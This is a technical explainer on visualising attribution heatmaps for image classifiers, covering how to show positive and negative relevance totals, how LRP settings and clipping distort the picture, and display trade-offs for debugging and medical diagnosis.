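A colour bar helps only if its labels are in the original units of relevance. Captum's optional bar for signed maps runs from −1 to 1 because the program has divided the relevance by b, so the user has to multiply the labels by b. If b is 8 and the program clipped any values, the user should mark the ends as "8 or more" and "−8 or less".

The bar should also name the output being explained, because a relevance of 0.1 is a tenth of a probability's range but may be a trivial part of a raw score. For the fireboat, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues explained the softmax value, a probability that depends on the scores of all labels. Sundararajan and Taly's sums for the digits refer to one label's raw score, before softmax.

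Even a correct colour bar has limited resolution. With 256 colours from −8 to 8, each colour covers a range of about 0.06, so the many tiny values in a long-tailed map share the same few colours. When the heatmap is overlaid on a photograph, the bar is misleading because its colours match the picture only where the photograph happens to match the bar's background.

If the network's score and the net sum are printed below each map, the viewer can tell whether a vivid map reflects a large output or almost nothing. Sundararajan and Taly printed the sum. The viewer still needs the value of b, because relevances of +1,000 and −999 have the same sum as a single +1. For Grad-CAM, the score is still useful context, but the colours don't divide it among the pixels.

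An interactive display can show a pixel's stored number when the viewer points at it, so the viewer doesn't have to judge it from the colour. The program must keep the original array, ideally with all three channels. If it reads the value from the blurred or enlarged map instead, it will show, to several decimal places, a number that the attribution method never produced. For Grad-CAM, the display should outline the whole cell instead of a single pixel. Captum can return a heatmap as an array, but that array contains colours instead of relevance values. Pointing shows only one pixel's value at a time, so viewers still need the colours to decide where to point, and it doesn't work on paper.

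## How can the totals of positive and negative evidence be made visible?

Looking up stored values one pixel at a time doesn't show a viewer the total evidence for the class or the total against it. The positive total P and the negative total N are sums over tens of thousands of pixels, so a program has to calculate them. Both also depend on the attribution method and its settings, and some methods can't produce negative relevance.

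### The same net sum from very different totals

Conservation fixes only P − N, so it allows all three maps below. The last column assumes a linear classifier and shows the net sum after the image loses a tenth of its positive evidence, perhaps because something covers part of the object.

| P | N | Net sum | Net sum with 10% less positive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
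| 102 | 100 | 2 | −8.2 |

A developer looking for fragile predictions would want to find the third map, and the network's score wouldn't help.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, plotted real images as points in a scatterplot, with the positive total on one axis and the negative total on the other. Each total summed the contributions that neurons in the preceding layer made to the activation of a curve-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. Diagonal lines joined the points with equal net sums.

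Some images were patches of uniform colour that neither excited nor inhibited the neuron, so both totals were close to zero. Other images had large totals of both signs, for example because a curve in one place excited the neuron while a curve elsewhere inhibited it. Both kinds of image can have a net sum of about zero, but the two kinds then lie far apart on the same diagonal.

The same plot would work for pixel attributions, provided the method satisfies conservation. Hamblin and colleagues multiplied gradients by activations, which doesn't guarantee conservation. In most hidden layers, the sums of the attributions still correlated almost perfectly with the scores they were meant to explain, but the correlation fell sharply when the attributions were calculated for pixels.

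### Where negative relevance comes from

Much of the negative relevance that Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues saw probably comes from edges. A neuron that detects an edge typically has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so pixels on the two sides contribute with opposite signs. Occasionally, an entire feature has negative relevance, meaning that it counts against the predicted class.

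Some functions are impossible to compute without such counter-evidence. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks on XOR, whose output should be on only if exactly one of two inputs is on. If both are on, a hidden feature for "at least one is on" raises the output, and another for "both are on" lowers it. If a display left out the negative part, the output would appear to have strong support even though it is zero.

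The amount of counter-evidence also depends on which output the map explains. The fireboat map explains a softmax probability, which falls when the score of another label rises. A feature that supports a competing label therefore counts against "fireboat", even if it has no effect on the raw score for "fireboat". A map of that raw score for the same image could have a much smaller N.

Large totals can also arise without any counter-evidence in the image. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features overlap, and negative weights then help to cancel the interference. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues found that different features tended to have large totals on the same images, as this explanation predicts. They had no way, in a full-sized network, to separate negative contributions that cancel interference from those that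 reflect counter-evidence.

For some methods, labelling the negative total N "evidence against" would be a mistake, because a negative sign means something else. *Relative Attributing Propagation* treats negative relevance as marking parts unrelated to the prediction, so N would largely measure how much irrelevant background the image contains. *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI* (2022) gives a small example in which an input below zero receives a strongly negative attribution that makes the predicted class more likely.

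### When can the negative values go?

In 2019, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues advised showing experts both positive and negative values at first, then dropping the negative ones if they are mostly redundant. In the fireboat example, negative pixels always appeared alongside positive ones, so no whole feature counted against the label.

That isn't enough to show that the negative values are redundant. A made-up photograph of a boat with three regions shows what else can go wrong:

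| Region | Positive relevance | Negative relevance | Net sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water jets | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Hull | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Crane | 1 | −4 | −3 |

With only the positive values, the water jets look more important than the hull, although the hull contributed more. The crane looks like weak evidence for the label, but it is evidence against it. All three regions contain both positive and negative pixels, so finding the two side by side would not have revealed either problem.

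A developer can test for redundancy as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions large enough to include both sides of an edge.
2. Add up the positive and the negative relevance in each region separately.
3. Look for regions with a negative net sum, because these count against the class.
4. Check whether negative relevance is roughly the same fraction of positive relevance in every region.

If no region counts against the class and negative relevance is the same fraction of positive relevance in every region, the negative values aren't needed to compare regions. Suppose that fraction is 80%. Dropping the negative values makes every region look five times as strong as its net contribution, but the hull still has the right strength relative to the water jets. The picture would still not show N, so the developer should print it.

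The word "initially" in the recommendation is a weakness. If one image in 50 contains a feature that counts against the class, an expert who inspects 20 images has a 67% chance of seeing no such image. The expert would then switch off the negative values and miss the feature when it appears. Misclassified images are especially likely to be exceptions, because the evidence against the wrong label may be what the developer needs to see. It would be safer to run the test on every image and turn the negative values back on whenever a region fails it.

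Nobody has shown that the advice works for doctors, either. The two comparisons in the 2019 paper varied the clipping and the outlines, but not whether the doctors could see negative values.

### How LRP's rules set the balance

The amount of negative relevance varies a lot between methods. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues use LRP to explain a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (*Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, 2021). They report that in an earlier comparison on such scans, most methods produced similar-looking maps that differed mainly in how much negative relevance they showed.

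In LRP, the user partly chooses this amount. One family of rules has two settings, α and β, with α − β = 1. For each unit of relevance it receives, a neuron passes α units to the inputs that contributed positively and −β units to those that contributed negatively. With α = 1 and β = 0, N is zero for every image with a positive score.

With α = 2 and β = 1, each neuron with inputs of both signs passes on 2 units of positive and 1 unit of negative relevance. This ratio is the same whether its negative inputs were 1% or 99% as large as its positive ones. The totals for the whole map still vary, because relevance of opposite signs from different neurons can cancel on the way to the pixels. But the rule discards the balance of evidence at every neuron, which makes P/N hard to interpret.

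A different rule, LRP-γ, retains some of that balance. It multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. Suppose a neuron's positive inputs add up to p and its negative inputs to −n, with n smaller than p, so that the neuron's net input is positive. For each unit of relevance it receives, the neuron passes on:

to its positive inputs: (1 + γ)p / ((1 + γ)p − n)

to its negative inputs: −n / ((1 + γ)p − n)

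These add up to 1, as conservation requires. To find the absolute relevance, add the magnitudes instead, and write c for n/p, the size of the negative inputs relative to the positive ones:

((1 + γ)p + n) / ((1 + γ)p − n) = 1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive this formula. For a neuron with c = 0.8, it gives the following results:

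| γ | Positive relevance passed on | Negative relevance passed on | Absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 4.33 | −3.33 | 7.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 1.16 |

The neuron, its inputs and the net relevance of 1 are the same in every row. Only the setting differs, yet the ratio of positive to negative relevance rises from 1.25 to almost 14. As γ grows further, the rule approaches the one with α = 1 and β = 0.

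The effect can compound over layers. With c = 0.8 in two successive layers, the absolute relevance could reach 9 × 9 = 81 if γ = 0, but only about 5.4 if γ = 1. These are upper limits, since opposite signs may cancel between layers. When c is close to 1, even a single neuron can produce very large totals. For example, with γ = 0 and c = 0.99, it turns one unit of relevance into 100 positive and 99 negative units.

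Much of the relevance at small γ may therefore be noise. In the heatmaps by Maess and colleagues, γ = 0.005 gave a noisy picture, while γ = 0.3 removed the noise but made the explanations of different classes harder to tell apart. On their quality score, γ = 0.04 did best for both photographs and handwritten digits. On a deletion test, the best values were 0.3 for the photographs and 0.07 for the digits. The size of N depends on γ, so there is no agreed size of N without an agreed value of γ.

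Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculated how large the two totals can become. Starting with one unit of relevance at the output and going back t layers, the α–β rule with β above zero guarantees:

P ≤ 2^(t−1) × (1 + β)^t and N ≤ 2^(t−1) × β × (1 + β)^(t−1)

These limits hold whatever the network's weights are, but they are too loose to show what a normal map looks like. With β = 1, two layers allow totals of up to 8 and 4, and 16 layers allow about two billion and one billion. With β = 0, the analysis confirms that P is at most 1 and N is zero. The paper also gives limits for LRP-γ, but only for γ above 1, which is much higher than the settings that did well in the tests by Maess and colleagues.

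P and N can therefore be compared between two images only if the method and its settings are the same. Changing γ from 0.04 to 1 could make a network's evidence look far more conclusive even though the network is unchanged.

### Do negative pixels matter to the network?

A rule that removes negative relevance gives a cleaner picture, but it may leave out pixels the network needs. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) examined this in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, using handwritten digits on an uneven grey background. Their method, R-LRP, avoids dividing by a neuron's total input, which can be close to zero. Its relevance values add up to the output only after they are multiplied by a common factor, so the ratio of the positive total to the negative total (P/N) is meaningful, but the individual totals have no natural unit.

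Nyiri and Gibaru kept a certain percentage of the most relevant pixels, turned the others black, and checked whether a small network still recognised the digit. When they ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, accuracy quickly passed 95% as they kept more pixels, but then fell when they kept between about 20% and 80%. They suggest that accuracy fell because the missing negative pixels were significant. Another possible reason is that a digit on a partly blackened background is unlike anything in the network's training data.

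They then ran a more direct test, ranking pixels by absolute relevance so that strongly negative pixels were among the first kept. With R-LRP, keeping the top 5% gave an accuracy above 98% for every digit. Ranking by signed relevance did better at very small percentages, so positive pixels seem to matter most there. The negative pixels appeared to lie closest to the digit.

This result comes from only one simple dataset and a network with two convolutional layers, but it casts doubt on the idea that negative values next to positive ones are redundant. Pixels beside a pen stroke may well belong to the same edge as the stroke. The network might depend on them to tell a 3 from an 8, even if a viewer could see where the digit is without them.

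### Displays that hide a sign

Even when a method produces both signs, the drawing often leaves out the negative values or their sign, as TruLens and Captum do by default. Research papers do this too. Moreno and colleagues list four ways to scale their video maps: positive values only, negative values only, both signs, or absolute values. They present only absolute values, so that the most important regions appear in brighter colours. A viewer therefore can't tell whether a bright mouth in one of their videos raised or lowered the network's estimate of depression.

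Clipping can hide negative values in a less obvious way. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* gives every value below the 80th percentile the weakest colour. Unless more than 80% of the pixels are negative, all negative pixels look the same as weakly positive ones. The final scale runs from 0 to 1, so viewers can't tell from it that the original values had signs.

The four-pixel map of +8, +2, −1 and −4 shows what remains in each case. Positive values alone give a total of 10, and absolute values give 15. Neither number reveals the balance, but 15 becomes useful together with the net sum of 5:

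P = (15 + 5) / 2 = 10 and N = (15 − 5) / 2 = 5

Someone who prefers to show absolute values in the heatmap could therefore print the absolute total and the net sum below it. The viewer would then know how much positive and negative evidence there was, but not where each was.

### Why faint pixels go unnoticed

Showing both signs in well-matched colours doesn't make the totals easy to see. A pixel's colour shows the relevance at that pixel, whereas a total also depends on how many pixels contribute to it. Ten thousand pixels at 1% of the maximum relevance add up to the same total as a hundred at the maximum, but most viewers will notice only the hundred.

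In the linear heatmap of the fireboat, more than nine tenths of the relevance is nearly invisible. This can distort the balance of positive and negative relevance when one is concentrated in a few spots and the other is spread thinly over a large area. If both had the same distribution, the same share of each would be visible and the balance would be preserved.

A network that identifies a boat by its funnel, for example, might also treat each part of a grassy background as weak evidence against "boat". The map would show a bright red funnel on a background that looks white, even if the grass's negative total were larger than the funnel's positive total. Symmetric normalisation doesn't solve this, because it matches colour intensity to individual pixel values, not to totals.

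Viewers can't correct for this by eye, but a program can add up the stored values exactly in a fraction of a second.

### Totals by slice and region

Dyrba and colleagues included such sums in an interactive display. Their brain scans have 100 × 100 × 120 points, too many to show in one picture, so the user moves through flat slices with sliders. A plot next to each slider shows the amount of positive and negative relevance in every slice, so the user can go straight to the slices with the most relevance.

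The plots can display both signs, but Dyrba and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0, which they describe as considering only positive relevance. An empty negative plot would therefore give little information about a patient. The plots also change shape when the user raises the threshold for showing relevance. Sums that leave out everything below the threshold miss the faint relevance that a viewer needs help with, so it would be better to calculate them from the complete map.

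The same idea would work for a photograph. A program could add up positive and negative relevance separately in every row and column and draw the totals along the edges of the heatmap. Weak evidence spread across a whole background would appear as a long, low band, even where the heatmap looks blank. The totals have to be separate because a row with +50 and −50 would otherwise look the same as an empty one.

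Totals by row or column don't take into account what the picture contains. *XRAI* (2019) builds on Integrated Gradients and assigns relevance to regions of the image, whose totals are easier to discuss than thousands of separate pixels. On a photograph of a dog, it could highlight both eyes and the snout independently, whereas Grad-CAM tended to highlight one spot, such as an eye, and expand from there.

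Dyrba and colleagues added up the relevance in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and compared the total with an independent measurement of its volume. The correlation was −0.87, so people with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. For relevance in the whole brain, the correlation was only −0.62. However, across ten separately trained versions of the network, the correlation for the hippocampus ranged from −0.88 to −0.44.

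Summarizing attributions by region has drawbacks too. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain why a network predicted that people would see a screen element as tappable. It warns that summaries by region may leave out important details and that XRAI's values can't be compared between examples. Values that add up to the prediction can be compared between examples. Users also needed practice to understand the maps, in which text beside a button could be important without being tappable itself.

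Boundaries between regions can create false counter-evidence. Automatic segmentation often places boundaries along visible edges, where positive and negative relevance tend to lie side by side. If an edge has +5 on the side of the boat and −4 on the side of the sky, a boundary along the edge makes the sky look like strong evidence against "boat". Extending each region by a few pixels would put both sides of the edge into the same region, but the extended regions would overlap, so their totals would no longer add up to those of the whole map.

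### Two bars beside the map

The simplest way to show the overall balance is to draw two bars next to the heatmap, one for P and one for N. For the four-pixel map, a red bar of length 10 and a blue bar of length 5 make the 2:1 ratio obvious. Both bars should start at zero, use the same scale and match the heatmap's colours. If viewers will compare several images, the bars for all of them should share one scale, as the heatmaps should.

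The program should calculate the bars from the stored relevance values, before any clipping, blurring or thresholds. It can also divide each bar into a solid part for relevance that is visible in the heatmap and a pale part for relevance too faint to see. In the earlier map of 1,000 positive pixels, with b = 100 and colours visible from 5% of the scale, the solid part would be 480 out of 980, so the viewer would know that about half of the evidence was missing from the picture.

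The net sum should also be shown as a number, because bars of 102 and 100 look almost equal and a viewer may not notice whether the difference is positive or negative. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues recommend labelling a heatmap with the class name, the prediction score and the meaning of any signs. The label should also give the attribution method and settings such as γ, because P and N are hard to interpret without them.

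The totals also depend on the level at which the program separates the signs. A pixel with channel values of +3, −2 and −1 adds 3 to both totals if the program separates the signs by channel, but nothing if it sums the channels first. Summing over larger units hides more evidence. If the program groups the four-pixel map into two regions, one with +8 and −4 and the other with +2 and −1, the net sums are 4 and 1. Calculating P and N from these sums gives 5 and 0, so none of the negative evidence appears in the totals.

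Hamblin and colleagues showed this kind of cancellation in the heatmap itself. They summed the positive and negative contributions at each location separately, then used red for excitation, blue for inhibition and green for places with both. Because they scaled the colours across images, patches with almost no attribution stayed blank. A map of net relevance would leave the green places white, even though they contain strong evidence of both signs. The colour scheme would need a clear legend, because Captum uses green for positive relevance.

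Grad-CAM and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 remove negative evidence. For these methods, a blue bar of length zero would suggest that there was no evidence against the class. The display should leave out the bar and include a note that the method doesn't measure negative evidence.

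## Which criteria conflict, and what does each common display give up?

Printing P and N beside the heatmap shows the balance of positive and negative evidence without changing any colours. But no single picture can meet all the other criteria when attributions are long-tailed, because anything that makes the weak pixels visible also changes how they compare with the strong ones.

### One map, several drawings

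A made-up map of 10,000 pixels shows how this happens:

| Number of pixels | Relevance of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +20 | +1,000 |
| 1,950 | +1 | +1,950 |
| 4,000 | −0.5 | −2,000 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

The positive total P is 2,950, the negative total N is 2,000 and the net sum is 950. There is about one and a half times as much evidence for the class as against it.

A colour's "ink" is its summed intensity over all pixels. A pixel at full red adds 1 to the red ink, and a pixel at 5% red adds 0.05. In a balanced picture, red ink divided by blue ink equals P/N, which is 1.475. The next table assumes that red and blue are equally strong colours.

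| Drawing | +20 | +1 | −0.5 | Red ink | Blue ink | Red ÷ blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, b = 20 | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 147.5 | 100 | 1.48 |
| Linear, b = 10 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 245 | 200 | 1.23 |
| Linear, b = 1 (99th percentile) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Square root, b = 20 | 100% | 22% | 16% | 486 | 632 | 0.77 |
| Each sign on its own scale | 100% | 5% | 100% | 147.5 | 4,000 | 0.04 |

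With b = 20, the ink ratio is correct, but if viewers can't see colours below 5% of the scale, all the negative pixels look white. These pixels hold 40% of the total magnitude, yet a viewer would conclude that nothing counted against the class. Captum's 98% cumulative rule produces the same picture, because the 50 strongest pixels hold 20% of the magnitude, so b stays at 20 unless the user raises `outlier_perc` to 21.

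Clipping at the 99th percentile makes every relevant pixel visible, but a pixel with relevance +20 now looks the same as one with +1, and the positive and negative evidence appear equal. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues accepted this loss for the top 1% of pixels, but they considered only positive pixels, so clipping could not distort the balance between positive and negative evidence. In this map, clipping affects only 0.5% of the pixels, but those pixels hold a third of the positive relevance.

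For any b between 1 and 20, the ink ratio is:

red ÷ blue = (b + 39) / 40

The largest bound that keeps −0.5 visible is b = 10, which gives a ratio of 1.23. This is a better compromise than b = 1, although the negative pixels are barely visible. A percentile rule wouldn't produce this bound, because no pixel in the map has a magnitude between 1 and 20.

The square root reverses the balance. To see why, take a total relevance T spread evenly over n pixels. With a power law, its ink is:

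n × (T / (n × b))^γ

For fixed T and b, the ink grows in proportion to n^(1−γ). With a square root (γ = 0.5), spreading the same evidence over four times as many pixels doubles its ink. The negative evidence in this map covers twice as many pixels as the positive evidence, so it gains more ink. Even a mild curve can mislead, because red and blue are already tied at a γ of about 0.735.

Scaling each sign separately is much worse, producing 27 times as much blue ink as red. Stretching one diverging colour map from the lowest value to the highest, as Zennit does by default, also fails badly because white then stands for +9.75. A pixel with zero relevance is 95% blue, and one with +1 is 85% blue. The picture shows 50 red dots on a blue background, although only 4,000 of the other 9,950 pixels are negative.

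### Averaging neighbouring pixels

Developers can also make a speckled heatmap clearer by averaging neighbouring pixels. Suppose that the program averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, and that 1,950 of the blocks each contain one +1, two −0.5 and one 0. These blocks add up to zero, so they turn white. If no other block mixes signs, the totals change as follows:

| | P | N | Net sum |
|---|---|---|---|
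| Before averaging | 2,950 | 2,000 | 950 |
| After averaging | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The picture is much cleaner, but the evidence now appears to be 20 to 1 in favour of the class.

Averaging can still be useful if the viewer wants to know each region's net contribution. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele smoothed the attributions from Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient (each pixel's value times its gradient) with Gaussian windows up to 257 pixels wide. They tested this on 448-by-448-pixel grids of four photographs from different classes. Their localisation score is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the photograph of the class being explained.

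Smoothing significantly improved both methods' scores on the network VGG11, and wider windows improved them more. It also separated positive and negative relevance, which had been mixed together, and left the positive relevance around the object. With the widest window, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM at the network's last convolutional layer.

Cancellation probably explains part of this improvement. If the 10,000-pixel map were such a grid, with the 50 strong pixels in the target quarter and the 1,950 mixed blocks spread evenly over all four, the target quarter would have 50% of the positive relevance before averaging and 100% afterwards, although the net sum of every quarter would be unchanged. The higher score is reasonable if the opposite signs within a block come from two sides of the same edge, but if they come from separate features, the averaging has hidden real evidence.

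Whether smoothing helps also depends on the network. It did not improve Input × Gradient on ResNet18, or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which re-centres the signals between layers around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this re-centring effectively randomises the signs of the contributions. A developer should therefore check that smoothing works on their network, and calculate P and N before applying it.

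### Which pairs of criteria conflict?

**Clarity and proportionality** conflict when relevance covers too wide a range. If colours are visible from 5% of the scale, an unclipped linear picture can show values that differ by a factor of up to 20. The values in the 10,000-pixel map differ by a factor of 40. There, b must be at least 20 to avoid clipping but at most 10 to show −0.5, so no linear scale can do both. The fireboat photograph has the same problem, with a factor of 25 even without the weakest pixels.

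A second panel solves this. One panel with b = 20 shows magnitudes from 1 to 20 in proportion, and another with b = 1 does the same from 0.05 to 1. Together they cover a factor of 400. Each panel needs its own legend, because full red means 20 in one and 1 in the other.

**Clarity and balance** also conflict, and the second panel doesn't help here, because the panel with b = 20 shows no visible blue and the panel with b = 1 shows a tie. A program could correct the ink ratio by using b = 1 for red and b = 1.475 for blue. But −0.5 would then look a third as strong as +1 instead of half, so printing P and N is better.

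**Clarity and precision** conflict only under some methods of making a heatmap clearer. Clipping makes the 50 strongest values unreadable, and averaging affects thousands of pixels. A square-root scale lets a viewer with a legend convert any intensity u back into its magnitude, b × u². With 128 colours for each sign, it distinguishes values near 0.5 about three times as finely as a linear scale does, but values near 20 only half as finely. It also makes proportionality and balance worse.

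Proportionality, precision and balance don't conflict with one another in this map. In principle, an unclipped linear scale with a legend satisfies all three. The ink ratio is always correct, but people can't see much of the ink.

A slider for b lets the viewer choose between these compromises. Moving it from 20 to 10 brings out the negative pixels, and moving it to 1 makes them strong. A slider for blurring offers a similar choice, and setting it to zero restores the original map. But no value of b gives both full visibility and the correct balance, so the display still needs printed totals. Viewers also have to remember the earlier pictures, and they may stop at the setting that best fits their expectations. Choosing a sensible default and showing the value of b would reduce that risk, and anyone who saves or prints the picture should include the setting.

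### What simplification costs, measured on a network

Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much information common simplifications remove. If a map correctly identifies the important pixels, a small change to them should be enough to change the network's prediction. Their test works as follows:

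1. Scale the relevance values to between 0 and 1, then divide them by their sum.
2. Change each pixel in proportion to its relevance, in the direction that increases the network's error.
3. Increase the strength of the change, ε, until the prediction changes. Call this strength ε⁻.
4. Repeat the test with 1 − R in place of R, so that the irrelevant pixels change most. Call the strength needed ε⁺.
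5. Average ε⁺ − ε⁻ over all images.

A higher score is better. The test with irrelevant pixels penalises a map that highlights a few strong pixels but misses others that matter, which is a form of poor coverage.

Valle and colleagues applied the test to VGG-16 with 5,000 correctly classified photographs. They scored each map three times: with three colour channels, after summing the channels, and after multiplying the sum by the greyscale photograph, which makes heatmaps look sharper.

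| Method | Three channels | One channel | Multiplied by photograph | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 231.76 | 176.86 | 127.79 | 45% |
| SmoothGrad | 93.40 | 74.61 | 44.38 | 52% |
| LRP | 101.65 | 93.93 | 66.07 | 35% |
| Guided backpropagation | 118.65 | 103.09 | 78.07 | 34% |
| Grad-CAM | 100.86 | 100.86 | 42.25 | 58% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 83.00 | 69.95 | 37.79 | 54% |

Every method lost at least a third of its score. Grad-CAM lost nothing when the channels were merged, presumably because it has only one value per location, but it lost the most when its heatmap was multiplied by the photograph. Grad-CAM scored higher than SmoothGrad before this multiplication, which dims the relevance of dark pixels, and lower afterwards.

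The test provides weaker evidence about merging channels. A map with three channels can change red, green and blue by different amounts, which allows more effective changes than a map with one value per pixel. This advantage doesn't make the sum the wrong number to show for a pixel's net contribution. The test also favours plain gradients, because it uses the gradient to decide the direction of every change. It provides no evidence about balance, because it uses only values between 0 and 1, or about clipping, which Valle and colleagues used but did not test separately.

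They also used the score to clean up maps, with a program that sets the weakest non-zero values to zero, one step at a time, and stops before the score falls. In their examples, this removed grass, stones and water and left mainly the object. This is a better criterion for removing pixels than a fixed percentile because it depends on how the network responds. But the program only preserves what the score measures, so it could still remove evidence against the class.

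### The common displays compared

*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024), which presents a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists the usual options for the last step of an explanation. A program can keep or remove negative relevance, stretch the colour range, blend the result with the image, or show only part of the map. That part can be the n most important regions, all regions above a minimum relevance, or the strongest regions up to a certain share of the total.

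All three ways of selecting part of the 10,000-pixel map can hide its negative evidence when they select single pixels by magnitude. The negative evidence isn't among the 2,000 strongest pixels, the pixels above a minimum magnitude of 0.5, or the strongest pixels that make up 59% of the total. These displays remove all the evidence against the class, though they may look as if they remove only noise.

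Gaya-Morey and colleagues removed negative relevance from every explanation in their comparison because some of the methods don't produce any. This treats the methods equally, but it discards information from those that measure evidence against a class.

The table below shows what each display does to long-tailed data, assuming that every display has a legend and that signed displays use red and blue of equal strength.

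| Display | Clarity | Proportionality | Precision | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, up to the largest magnitude | Poor, weak pixels look blank | Yes | Yes, but weak values share few colours | Correct ink, but much of it invisible |
| Linear, clipped at the 99th percentile | Good | Only below b | Only below b | Understates the sign with the strongest pixels |
| Linear, 98% cumulative rule | Poor if a few pixels hold over 2% of the relevance | Only below b | Only below b | Close to correct ink, but often invisible |
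| Square root | Good | No | Yes | Overstates evidence spread over many pixels |
| Diverging, lowest to highest value | Poor, zero has a colour | No | Yes | Misleading |
| Each sign on its own scale | Varies by sign | Only within a sign | Yes, with two legends | Misleading |
| Absolute values | Depends on b | For magnitudes | Sign lost | Not shown |
| Positive values only | Depends on b | For positive values | Negative values lost | Not shown |
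| Blurred or averaged | Good for regions | For local averages | No | Opposite signs cancel |
| Outlines of the strongest regions | Good for large regions | No | No | Usually not shown |
| Overlay on a photograph | Weaker than the plain heatmap | Disturbed by the photograph | Poor | Inherits the heatmap's faults |
| Two linear panels with printed P and N | Good | Yes, within each panel's range | Yes | Yes, as numbers |

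The last display gives up compactness and simplicity. It needs two pictures, two legends and two totals, which is too much for a phone screen or a page with 20 examples. If only one picture fits, a moderately clipped linear map with printed totals is probably the best general choice.

A developer can combine several displays from the table, but the result has the faults of each. For example, an overlay of blurred absolute values loses the signs, the individual pixels and the original colours.

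### Debugging a network

In his thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bermúdez Schettino (2022) concludes that "there is no global optimum for heatmaps" and that the best one depends on the use case. His deletion tests on 50 photographs of axolotls support this, since the best γ for one combination of LRP rules depended on which patches he removed first. A γ of roughly 0.1 to 1 did best when he started with the most relevant patches, and values near zero did best when he started with the least relevant. A larger γ favours positive relevance, so it suits a test that concentrates on positive features.

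A developer debugging a network needs to see evidence for and against a label. In a photograph of a dalmatian, Bermúdez Schettino found that the dog's shadow counted against the label "dalmatian". He suspects that the training images included few shadows of dogs. Clouds counted against "alp", perhaps because the network had learned to expect clear skies over the Alps. A map that shows only positive values would leave both features blank, and so might a linear map if their relevance is spread thinly.

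A clear display can also hide a bug in the attribution code. When Bermúdez Schettino ran LRP without safeguards against division by very small numbers, some heatmaps had patches in which relevance was several orders of magnitude too large. These patches were more or less visible depending on the plotting settings. On an unclipped linear scale, such a patch would make everything else look blank, which should alert the developer, but with clipping it could pass for ordinary strong evidence.

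For debugging, two linear panels with printed totals are therefore worth the space. Printing the network's score next to the net sum also helps. The faulty patches arose when conservation failed, so a gap between the score and the net sum too large for the biases to explain would reveal the problem whatever the colours.

### Comparing models

Comparing two networks requires the same attribution method, settings and drawing rule for both, and the same b if their relevance values share a unit.

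Rao and colleagues' finding about batch normalisation makes smoothing risky here. With Input × Gradient, the same blur could produce clean regions for one network and speckles for another. A viewer might think that only the first network had found the object, although the difference came from how the layers handle signs. Unsmoothed maps and separate totals for each region avoid this.

A few chosen photographs also say little about a whole model. Rao and colleagues therefore average many maps in groups:

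1. Put the photograph of the class being explained in the same corner of every grid.
2. Sort the maps by how much of their positive relevance falls in that corner.
3. Divide them into groups, with small groups for the best and worst results, such as the top 2% and the bottom 2%.
4. Average the maps in each group and draw one picture per group.

This shows typical results as well as rare failures. Averaging works here because the target is always in the same place. In ordinary photographs, objects appear in different positions, so the average would be blurred. Positive relevance in one image can also cancel negative relevance in another, so a comparison of balance should average P and N separately.

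Explanations also have to be compared at the same layer, because Grad-CAM is usually computed at the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients at that layer too, the two methods performed similarly on the grids. Comparing a neat Grad-CAM picture for one model with a speckled Integrated Gradients picture for another would therefore mostly show the difference between the methods.

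The reliability score of Valle and colleagues can't settle the comparison either. They recommend it only for comparing explanations of the same model, because its scale changes from one network to another.

### Assisting a diagnosis

A doctor needs to examine the scan itself, find the relevant places in it and judge whether they make medical sense. To help with this, the brain scan display by Dyrba and colleagues lets the user move through the slices and change the relevance threshold, the transparency of the overlay and the minimum size of a cluster, which is a group of neighbouring points above the threshold. The program names the brain region under the cursor and can draw its outline. The network's estimated likelihood of Alzheimer's disease appears above the scan, along with the patient's age and sex.

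Adjustable transparency eases the conflict between seeing the heatmap and seeing the scan. Outlining a brain region is safer than outlining areas of strong relevance, because it marks the anatomy without hiding any values inside the region.

Dyrba and colleagues added a minimum cluster size to reduce visual noise from single points with high relevance, but it can also hide strong evidence. If the 50 strong pixels in the 10,000-pixel map were isolated, a threshold just above 1 and a minimum size of two pixels would remove all of them, even though they hold 1,000 units of positive relevance, more than the net sum. A small lesion could disappear in the same way, so the display should show how much relevance the current settings hide.

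Doctors who compare patients also need fixed settings. Dyrba and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.2 for all their group maps to make them easier to compare. An interactive display could offer a standard view and a button that restores it after the user moves the sliders.

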